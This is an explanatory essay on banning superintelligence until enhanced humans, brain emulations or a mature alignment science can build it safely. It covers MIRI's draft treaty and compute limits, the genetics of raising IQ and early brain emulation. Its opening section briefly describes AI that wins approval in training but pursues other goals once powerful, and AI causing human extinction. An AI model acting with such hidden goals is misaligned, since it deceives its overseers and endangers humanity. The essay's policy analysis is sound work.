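# Banning Advanced AI Until Enhanced Humans, Brain Emulations or a Mature Alignment Science Can Build It Safely

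## The proposal to wait and what it waits for

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they intend to build it, and a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it. Some of these people see no need for the technology at all. Others want humanity to have it eventually, and would keep the ban only until someone can build it safely. The builders might be people with enhanced intelligence, human minds running as computer simulations, or ordinary researchers with a much better science of AI alignment than today's.

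Their main worry is alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. Developers build a modern AI system by starting with billions of random numbers, called weights, and running an automated process that repeatedly adjusts them to produce better answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argued for a ban, compare this to growing a plant, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A gardener can grow one with water, soil and sunlight while knowing very little about photosynthesis. Developers can likewise produce a capable system without knowing what goals it has, and a system that learned to win approval in training may turn out to pursue something else once it has more power. Developers can notice this in a weak system and try again, but on this argument there may be nobody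 left to try again after a superintelligence goes wrong.

Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

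A ban on advanced AI can be permanent, fixed in length or conditional. A fixed pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned to build advanced AI safely by then. A conditional ban ends only when a stated condition is met, so it could last forever. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, calls this kind of ban a "Halt". Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a Halt as a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk".

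People do not always distinguish between different kinds of pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what they meant by a pause.

### Three things to wait for

Enhanced people would come from human intelligence amplification, which is any method that raises the problem-solving ability of living people or people not yet born. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind researchers a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They hope such people could solve the alignment problem rather than only believe they had, as they think present researchers would.

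A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. Building one would require scanning the brain's structure, working out how the parts behave, and running the result on a computer. An emulated researcher could in principle think faster than a living one and work alongside copies of itself. Emulation appeals to people worried about alignment because an emulation should inherit a person's values as well as their intellect.

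A mature alignment science would consist of theory, methods and evidence that let people predict and secure a system's alignment before they build it, roughly as an engineer can show that a bridge will carry its load before anyone drives over it. Developing this science requires time and good researchers, but not enhanced humans or brain emulations. Some AI companies hope to develop it without a long halt by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues think this plan might work but call it an irresponsible gamble.

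### From a six-month pause to an open-ended one

In March 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The limit on computing power also had to fall as training methods improved. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take at least half that long.

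The article sets no explicit condition for ending the moratorium. It suggests one exemption, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but Yudkowsky would drop it at once if it complicated the ban. Biotechnology is also the field that would have to produce enhanced people. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (blogging as tsvibt, 2025) describes Yudkowsky as seeing human intelligence amplification as a main way out of the danger, perhaps the main one, once the world has secured an unstable delay.

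In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI development. They want it to last "for a long period of time" (*Resources for Chapter 13*) but not forever, and the supplement's page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* gives two reasons. The first is that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to make AI, or some rogue actor would get round the ban. The second is that keeping humanity at its present level indefinitely would probably take draconian control over what people think and do, and they believe humanity's descendants should be free to become what they wish and explore the stars. They therefore think the ban needs an "off-ramp", and the best one they can think of is to give biotechnology time to make people much smarter.

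*Why would making humans smarter help?* presents enhancement as one of several paths worth heavy investment, the most promising that Yudkowsky and Soares know of, but "very uncertain" to pan out. They reject the reading that this is a plan to breed geniuses who then beat the AI companies. Enhancement also cannot run alongside AI development, since enhanced researchers might still need years or decades to do the work. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page of the supplement, makes the analogy that 1908 technology could not have produced a cyborg horse in time to compete with the Model T. Readers who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown and argue about the rest afterwards.

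A much broader appeal followed a month after the book. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition that stays in place until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October. The signatories range from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, to Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The statement does not mention enhanced people or emulations, so signing it did not mean endorsing a wait for either.

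The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*. Hardin, writing for the institute, also reports a poll that it released with the statement, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

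The idea has since reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

### What MIRI's draft would stop and what it would allow

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the fullest draft of such a ban in November 2025. A conference version by Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) followed in July. The draft's fifteen articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China.

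For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that in advance, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains an AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

The limits apply to the amount of computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states a preference for limiting capabilities directly. But developers learn what a system can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late. They can estimate FLOP before a run begins, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

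| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run beforehand; US and Chinese inspectors must approve it; only listed techniques allowed; the coalition can pause it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the coalition licenses it for a purpose such as medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluation |
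| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running a model that predates the agreement | Allowed, whatever its size |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard processor for AI work, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, running at half their theoretical speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 such chips unmonitored and requires owners of larger sets to put them in declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

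The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. A training run of that size cost only around a million dollars for a developer with enough chips, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computation. MIRI set the ceiling below the frontier because it expected another year or two of progress before any agreement took effect, and because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

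A cap on computation alone would not limit AI capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI says newer data suggest a faster fall. Even at the slower rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could then reach it in a week.

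The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of more powerful AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted. The commentary allows other fields to be added if they look likely to lead to superintelligence. One of its examples is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which brain emulation would require.

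A ban might also restrict alignment researchers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the most extreme shutdowns are concerned only with what to forbid, and so can fail to make room for the research that the delay is supposed to allow. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports building the capacity to restrain AI. MIRI's draft is less extreme than a total shutdown because it allows large runs to be licensed for safety evaluations, but it would limit most alignment work to old or small models.

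Those old models stay in use, including those trained far past the new ceiling. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because the systems of mid-2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much on their own. They warn that once someone has trained a system that can automate much of that research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and the monitoring would be more invasive. Models have become much more capable in the year since, so this permission is probably the most outdated part of the draft.

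The agreement formally has "unlimited duration", with a review conference every three years, and its articles contain no conditions for ending it. The accompanying report tentatively suggests some, such as a strong alignment field with a years-long record of success. MIRI's summary doesn't mention enhanced people either. It says the waiting time is for strengthening global coordination, making critical infrastructure more resilient and researching how to design superhuman minds safely.

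### What has to be true for waiting to work

As a way of eventually getting safe superintelligence, the strategy depends on four claims:

1. The ban lasts long enough.
2. The thing people are waiting for arrives while the ban still holds.
3. People can recognise it when it arrives.
4. Its arrival makes building superintelligence less dangerous.

The advocates themselves have doubts about whether a ban can last long enough, whether what it waits for will arrive, and whether people would recognize it. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the agreement in force for as long as necessary "may not be practical", given countries that stay outside it and secret projects inside it. Leaders could end up weighing the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of dropping the ban and building superintelligence themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares's own account of enhancement leaves its arrival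 uncertain. In explaining why present researchers need help, they write that humans are not yet at the level where thinking they have solved alignment is good evidence that they have. They compare the situation to alchemy, whose practitioners reliably fooled themselves. If that is right, a panel of today's experts could lift the ban in the sincere but mistaken belief that alignment was solved.

The claim about danger could also be wrong in less obvious ways. Yudkowsky and Soares think it reasonable to worry that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power, though they expect careful selection and good institutions to keep that risk manageable. They also raise the possibility that incomplete brain science would give AI developers useful ideas before it could enhance anyone's mind. Similarly, they expect research into how existing AI models work to yield enough understanding to build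 much more efficient AI long before it yields enough to align it.

The strategy needs all four claims to hold, so moderate confidence in each gives only low confidence in the whole strategy. If, for illustration, each claim has a 70% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Waiting for several things at once does improve the odds that at least one arrives. And a ban that collapsed after twenty years would still have delayed advanced AI by twenty years, which someone who expects the present course to end in extinction might think worthwhile whatever came next.

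## How far and how soon human intelligence could be raised

Nobody knows Einstein's or von Neumann's IQ, so it is hard to turn the hope for people somewhat beyond them into a target. Benson-Tilsen's goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) is to create many people whose cognitive ability is 7 standard deviations (SD) above average. A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is. On IQ tests it is 15 points and the average is 100, so 7 SD above average would be an IQ of 205. If ability follows a bell curve that far out, about one person in a trillion reaches this level, so probably none of the roughly 8 billion people alive do. An IQ test couldn't confirm that someone had reached it, because test makers have nobody to calibrate such scores against.

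Most proposals for raising human intelligence work through genes. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all very slightly. Researchers look for them by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results, and give each variant a weight. Adding up the weights of the variants a person carries gives a polygenic score, a rough prediction of that person's IQ. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, a score of this kind accounted for 12% of the differences in general ability among 25-year-olds. Twin studies of the same group estimated that genes accounted for 66% of the differences by age 17, so the scores still miss most of the genetic influence.

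### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection adds a step to ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates each embryo's polygenic score. The parents pick the embryo with the highest score. Clinics can already do this, but the gain in intelligence is small.

The gain depends on how much the scores differ among the embryos and on how many embryos there are. Let R² be the share of IQ differences in the population that the score accounts for. Among unrelated people, the score's predictions have an SD of 15 × √R² points. Embryos from the same parents are more alike, with half as much variance (the square of the SD), so the SD among them is 15 × √(R²/2). The best of several random draws from a bell curve lies a known distance above the average: 1.16 SD for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.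 This gives:

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × √(R²/2) × 15

For ten embryos and an R² of 0.12, the gain is 1.54 × 0.245 × 15, or about 5.7 IQ points.

In practice the gain would probably be smaller. Many embryos never lead to a birth, and if only five of the ten could (an illustrative figure), the gain would fall to 4.3 points. Scores also often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that scores predict partly by picking up people's ancestry, or the home environment that their parents' genes helped to create. Siblings share both, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing between embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* makes the same point about the companies selling these tests, whose product is a comparison within one family.

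Karavani, Zuk and colleagues checked the formula by simulation in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They paired the genomes of young Greek men at random and worked out what each pair's children could inherit. Their score explained only 4.3% of IQ differences. Using it to select among ten embryos gave an average gain of about 3 points. The gain was 2.5 points with five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle.

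Scores have improved since then. A newer commercial score correlated at 0.355 with results on a short reasoning test among 4,642 pairs of British siblings. After correcting for the noise in such a short test and adding a smaller American sample, the estimated correlation with underlying ability is about 0.45, which would mean a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. The developer has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't verify the score's accuracy.

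The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selecting among ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 6 points. This figure relies on an estimate that common genetic variants explain at most 14% of IQ differences within families. The estimate comes from imperfect tests, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher.

The table applies the formula to all three scores, on the assumption that every embryo is viable.

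| Embryos | 2019 score (4.3% of differences) | 12% score | Newer commercial score (sibling correlation 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 4.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 5.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 9.2 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 11.9 points | 15.4 points |

Individual children would vary widely around these averages. Karavani and colleagues considered a generous case in which the score explains 15% of IQ differences and the parents' traits supply the rest of the genetic information. The best of ten embryos from average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125. About a quarter of such children would still have below-average IQs. For comparison, The Infinitesimal notes that one person's results typically differ by 8 points when they retake a test a month later.

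Each additional embryo raises the expected gain by less than the one before. With the 12% score, gaining 15 IQ points would take about 28,000 embryos. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Heritable polygenic editing* that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation, which they call infeasible.

### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

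Choosing whole embryos is inefficient because each embryo's best chromosomes come with its worst. Suppose a laboratory could choose each of a person's 46 chromosomes separately. If, for illustration, the chromosomes are equally important and independent of one another, each contributes a spread of 1/√46 SD to the score. Picking the best of ten candidates for each chromosome would then raise the total by 46 × 1.54 ÷ √46, or about 10.4 SD, compared with 1.54 SD for picking the best of ten complete, unrelated genomes.

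Having ten candidate chromosomes for each place would require several donors, so the child would have many genetic parents. A couple using only their own chromosomes would have two candidates for each place and could gain about 3.8 SD on the score. That is about 20 IQ points if the score explains 12% of the variance in IQ and predicts IQ equally well within families.

Besides chromosome selection, Benson-Tilsen discusses a method called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and leaves each new cell with one set. A laboratory would put stem cells through meiosis, read the DNA of the resulting cells, pick the best and join two of them into a cell that has two sets again. It would then repeat the process, with each round replacing a human generation. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could supply more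 than 10 SD of selection on the score in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. The estimate depends on someone finding a way to put human cells through meiosis and keep the resulting cells growing in a dish.

Nobody can do that yet, though several groups have managed parts of it. *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions* (2025) came from the geneticist George Church's laboratory, which got human stem cells about two-thirds of the way through meiosis, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish*. A new start-up intends to complete the process.

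In September 2025, another group made human eggs a different way, by putting the DNA of skin cells into donor eggs. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* reports that the chromosomes divided unevenly, probably because they had paired at random instead of with their proper partners. Paula Amato, one of the researchers, expected clinical trials of the technique to be at least a decade away.

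Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) reports that the company turned blood cells into stem cells, then grew those into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. Conception still has to bring the eggs to maturity. Katsuhiko Hayashi, a Japanese collaborator of the company, produced healthy mouse pups from skin cells in 2016, but the process has proved much harder in larger animals. *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, a review from September 2026, says researchers have not yet made working human eggs or sperm from stem cells.

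Growing sperm in the lab is no easier. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that a University of Pennsylvania team grew early human sperm cells by transplanting tissue into mice, but the cells didn't mature. According to *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, only mouse cells had completed the last stages of sperm development outside the body by August 2026, though some groups now claim to have done it with human cells. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) covers scientists' doubts about those claims and about the safety of using such sperm.

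Even a laboratory that could carry out meiosis would have to turn its chosen cell into a healthy embryo. Cells carry epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks on their DNA and the proteins around it that affect which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have distinctive patterns of these marks, and some marks differ between the copies of a gene inherited from the mother and the father. A stem cell grown in a dish lacks the right pattern, so an embryo made from it may not develop normally, however good its genes are. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. One possible way round it is to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, which already have the right marks.

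Evidence from animals suggests the problem is serious. *Genetic and Epigenetic Risks of Male Infertility in ART* reports abnormal marks at parent-specific genes in laboratory-made eggs and sperm. *In Vitro Gamete Production in Mammals* (2025) reports that some methods produce shorter-lived offspring. A similar defect in humans might not be noticed for decades.

### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing would change DNA directly instead of relying on chance to produce a good combination of variants. A laboratory would take an embryo or stem cell and change each variant on a list to its preferred version. Doctors already use the editing tool CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease. Raising intelligence would require far more changes in a single cell, which biologists call multiplex editing.

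Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants in an embryo might become technically possible in about 30 years. Their calculations mostly concern disease. Changing ten variants, for example, would in theory cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. Some of these gains are so large because a few rare variants give strong protection. The researchers mention intelligence only as a possible later target, and the effects on it would be much smaller. A typical variant linked to a complex trait shifts it by less than 1% of an SD, which is 0.15 IQ points. At that rate, a 15-point gain would take at least 100 correct edits, and a 7 SD gain would take at least 700.

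Editing embryos also requires more exact knowledge than choosing between them. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect can be a reliable marker for an influential one nearby. Selecting for the marker still works because the embryo inherits both, but editing the marker alone would do nothing. Most of the variants in today's scores might be markers, and Visscher and colleagues say that very few of the variants that cause common diseases are known with certainty. If half the edited variants were only markers, half the expected gain would be lost.

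CRISPR can also cut DNA in the wrong place. In Visscher and colleagues' model, frequent and harmful mistakes like this substantially reduce the health and fertility of people with edited genomes. Editing stem cells would let a laboratory grow many copies and discard the faulty ones, but would raise the epigenetic problem. Editing a fertilised egg avoids that problem but leaves little chance to check for mistakes before the embryo starts to grow.

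Three of the paper's critics responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), which argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Even Jonathan Anomaly, of the embryo-screening company Herasight, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that multiplex editing "may be quite a few years away".

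### From 50 IQ points to seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen estimates how far genetic methods could raise IQ. A genetic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of √0.12, or about 0.35, with IQ. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to a third, so raising the score by 10 SD should raise IQ by about 3.3 SD, or 50 points. The average child produced this way would have an IQ of about 150.

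That is less than half the increase needed for an average of 7 SD. The full increase would require about 20 SD of selection with the same score, or about 16 SD with the newer sibling correlation of 0.45. In theory, there is enough genetic variation for this. If there were 10,000 variants with equal effects, each with two equally common versions, a genome with the better version in every position would be about 141 SD above the average score.

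A large programme could also get some people to 7 SD without raising the average that far. The children's IQs would still vary because the score misses most of what affects IQ. If their average IQ were 150 and their SD about 14 points, roughly one in 20,000 would reach 7 SD, an IQ of 205, or about 50 in a million births. These figures are illustrative and assume that IQ still follows a bell curve at the extreme.

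It is harder to know whether an extra 10 SD on a score would have the effect the formula predicts. About one person in 10²³ would have such a score by chance, so nobody has ever had one. Researchers estimate the effect of each variant by comparing ordinary people, and within that range the effects seem mostly to add up. But interactions between variants that are hardly ever found together would not show up in the data. The Infinitesimal describes one puzzling result, from an analysis of British IQ data, in which the direct effects of variants on children were negatively correlated (−0.59) with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. Nobody has a good explanation for this.

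Benson-Tilsen discusses another reason for caution, "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. Under this principle, if evolution could easily have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably would have harmed survival or reproduction in some way. Higher intelligence might, for example, come with a greater risk of mental illness. Carmi Lab notes that variants linked to higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism, although the newer commercial score showed no positive link with autistic symptoms in children.

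Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why the law might not rule out large gains. Everyone carries mildly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, and a laboratory could select against them much more strongly. A brain that uses more energy is also less of a disadvantage when food is plentiful. People might accept having fewer children in exchange for greater intelligence, a trade that natural selection would not favor. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they don't establish how much is possible before the side effects become serious. In Visscher and colleagues' model, moving a trait far from the average can greatly reduce health and fertility if natural selection has been keeping that trait near its present level.

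A gain of 50 points is a reasonable statistical projection from current evidence, but it hasn't been tested. An average gain of 7 SD would require much better scores or much more extrapolation.

### Raising the intelligence of adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up and let people choose the risks for themselves. One proposal is to edit the same variants in adults' brain cells. Benson-Tilsen gives an "optimistic ceiling" of 2 or 3 SD for this method, because many of the relevant genes are active in childhood but not in adulthood. Editing tools would also miss many cells and damage the DNA in others.

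Two or three SD could still be enough if the patients were chosen carefully. About one person in 32,000 is at least 4 SD above average, or about 250,000 people worldwide. If the gains added to their existing ability, some of these people could reach 6 or 7 SD. But delivering the edits remains a basic obstacle. Visscher and colleagues say it is unclear whether editing in living patients will ever work for traits that involve many genes, especially in organs as difficult to reach as the brain.

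Brain implants are further along as medical devices, but it is less clear how they would improve thinking. Existing implants mostly aim to restore lost abilities, for instance by letting a paralysed person control a computer. Benson-Tilsen sees little promise in connecting the brain to a computer, because programmers don't know what the computer should do to improve someone's reasoning. Connecting distant parts of the brain to each other might help more. Long nerve fibres take up about half the human brain, and electronic links could carry signals faster in less space.

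Benson-Tilsen guesses that such a device would need more than a million connections to have a major effect, while current devices have fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's first human implants had 1,024 electrodes. Going from 10,000 to a million would take between six and seven doublings, or about 20 years at an illustrative rate of one doubling every three years. Existing electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so adding more of them would damage the brain.

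Linking two people's brains might require only a hundredth as many connections, which would make it easier to try. Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether it would make the pair much better at solving philosophical problems. Other proposals include transplanting more than 100 million neurons into the brain and using signalling molecules to restore a child's capacity to learn. Neither is an established way to raise ability in healthy adults. Benson-Tilsen, who compares the methods in a summary table, warns that its numbers are made up.

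### Companies and the law

Parents in the United States can already buy embryo screening for intelligence. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports on a visit to Herasight, which tests embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height, longevity and IQ. Fertility clinics don't offer polygenic screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026). *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), which examined breast cancer risk, usually found only modest differences between one couple's embryos. It advises against using polygenic screening alone as a routine way to choose embryos.

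Ishii (2026) proposes in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that policymakers consider prohibiting the practice, possibly with later exceptions for serious adult-onset diseases. Ishii also warns that parents may treat a child as a product and be disappointed by the result. Such a ban would end the only genetic method of raising intelligence now in use.

Heritable editing faces much stronger legal barriers. According to *Briefly Noted* in Biopolitical Times, scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit it. In the United States, a recurring clause in federal spending laws prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but private companies can still do laboratory work. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York company that wants to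 correct disease-causing genes in embryos. The company is not trying to raise intelligence, but better editing tools could eventually serve both purposes.

Part of the opposition dates from 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. China imprisoned him, and many scientists called for a moratorium. In May 2025, professional bodies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. If governments agreed to one starting that year, clinical trials could not legally begin until 2035.

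Some countries may be more willing than others to allow embryo editing for intelligence. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported it, far more than in any other country studied. They suggest that governments might permit such enhancement for fear of falling behind countries that do. Advocates of a conditional AI ban would therefore have the awkward task of persuading governments to prohibit advanced AI together while allowing embryo editing, which many of them have outlawed.

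### A timetable for each route

For genetic methods, scientists would have to develop the technology, run trials and observe the first children for some years. It would then take another 20 to 25 years before children born after that could become researchers. The dates below are illustrative earliest dates, which allow five years for safety follow-up and no delay for changing the law.

| Method | Technology ready | Wider use after follow-up | First adult researchers | Likely average gain |
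|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from 5–10 embryos | Now | Now | 2047–2052 | 3–7 points |
| Repeated selection with lab-grown cells | 2035 or later | 2040 | 2060–2065 | Up to about 50 points, if the formula holds |
| Multiplex editing of embryos | About 2055 | 2060 | 2080–2085 | Unknown; 15 points needs at least 100 edits |
| Editing adult brains | No reliable date | No reliable date | Soon after treatment | At most 30–45 points |
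| Brain implants | No reliable date | No reliable date | Soon after surgery | Unknown |

The 2035 date for lab-grown cells comes from Amato's estimate of when clinical trials of one kind of egg might begin. Repeated selection would require several further advances, so it could easily take longer. Five years is also a short time to watch for harm. If regulators waited until the first children reached 20, the first researchers from a wider programme would be ready in 2075 at the earliest. But children in the early trials would grow up sooner than the table's dates, though there might be only a few of them.

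The method available soonest is therefore much too weak for the stated purpose, and the strongest genetic methods would probably take more than thirty years to produce adult researchers. Benson-Tilsen accepts that children take a long time to grow up but thinks the world probably has enough time. A method that worked on adults could shorten the wait considerably, which is a good reason to fund research on it despite its uncertain prospects.

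### Whether permitted AI could speed up the biology

A ban on advanced AI might slow this work by removing a useful research tool. MIRI's draft treaty would limit the loss by exempting applied research, existing models and licensed medical training runs.

Existing AI models can do some of the relevant work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, and specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Similar tools might help researchers design more precise gene editors or better ways of delivering them to cells. But an editor has to do more than attach to a target, and researchers would still need to test whether it worked safely in living cells.

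AI could also help with lab-grown eggs. The company Conception uses deep learning to compare its cells with a large dataset from human ovaries. This may help it learn sooner whether a new recipe has given the cells the right characteristics, perhaps including the epigenetic marks an embryo needs.

How much of this would remain legal depends on when a ban began and how strict it was. The draft's present wording would let companies keep using GPT-6, but they could not freely train a successor, because GPT-6 is already far above the training limit. Biologists could lose GPT-6 too if governments later restricted existing models. Specialised biology models would be easier to exempt.

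AI would save the most time in designing molecules and choosing experiments. It could help get lab-grown eggs or multiplex editing ready for trials sooner, perhaps by many years. It would do much less to shorten a pregnancy, a safety study that follows children as they grow, or the two decades a child takes to become a researcher.

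## Whether emulated human brains could come first

A child born with better genes would still need about two decades to become a researcher. An emulation copied from an adult's brain could in principle start work with that adult's education and experience. But making the copy is hard, and nobody has yet done it even for a worm with about 300 neurons.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap to whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer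 about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

### From a preserved brain to a running copy

Some of the data has to come from living brains, where researchers record when neurons fire, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. The rest comes from dead tissue. A laboratory preserves the brain's structure with chemicals, cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographs each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue to about twenty times its size so that an ordinary light microscope can show the finest structures. Both imaging methods destroy the brain, so a person would have to die before being emulated.

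Software then follows each neuron from image to image and marks its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other cells. This produces a wiring diagram called a connectome. The software makes mistakes, such as splitting one neuron into two, and people have to find and correct them. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

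The next step is to give every neuron a mathematical model. In one of the simplest, called leaky integrate-and-fire, a single number represents the neuron's voltage. Signals from some neighbours raise the voltage, signals from others lower it, and between signals it drifts back to a resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending signals to other neurons, and the voltage resets. Researchers adjust the model's settings, such as the strength of each synapse, until its activity matches their recordings. The computer then runs all the neurons together in tiny time steps, taking in signals from a real or virtual body and sending commands back.

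Researchers can test an emulation of an animal's brain against recordings they held back from the fitting, the animal's behaviour, and the real brain's response when they switch particular neurons on or off. Switching neurons can help distinguish between models that fit the same passive recordings. MIT's McGovern Institute quotes one researcher, Brown, who sees no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means and worries that people could harm themselves for the sake of a digital model that isn't really them.

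### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect but gives much less information about what the connections do. Electron microscopes reveal shapes, and different receptor proteins look alike, so the images don't show how a synapse will respond to a given chemical. They also miss hormones and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Expansion microscopy can label some of the proteins. Nobody knows how many of these details an emulation needs.

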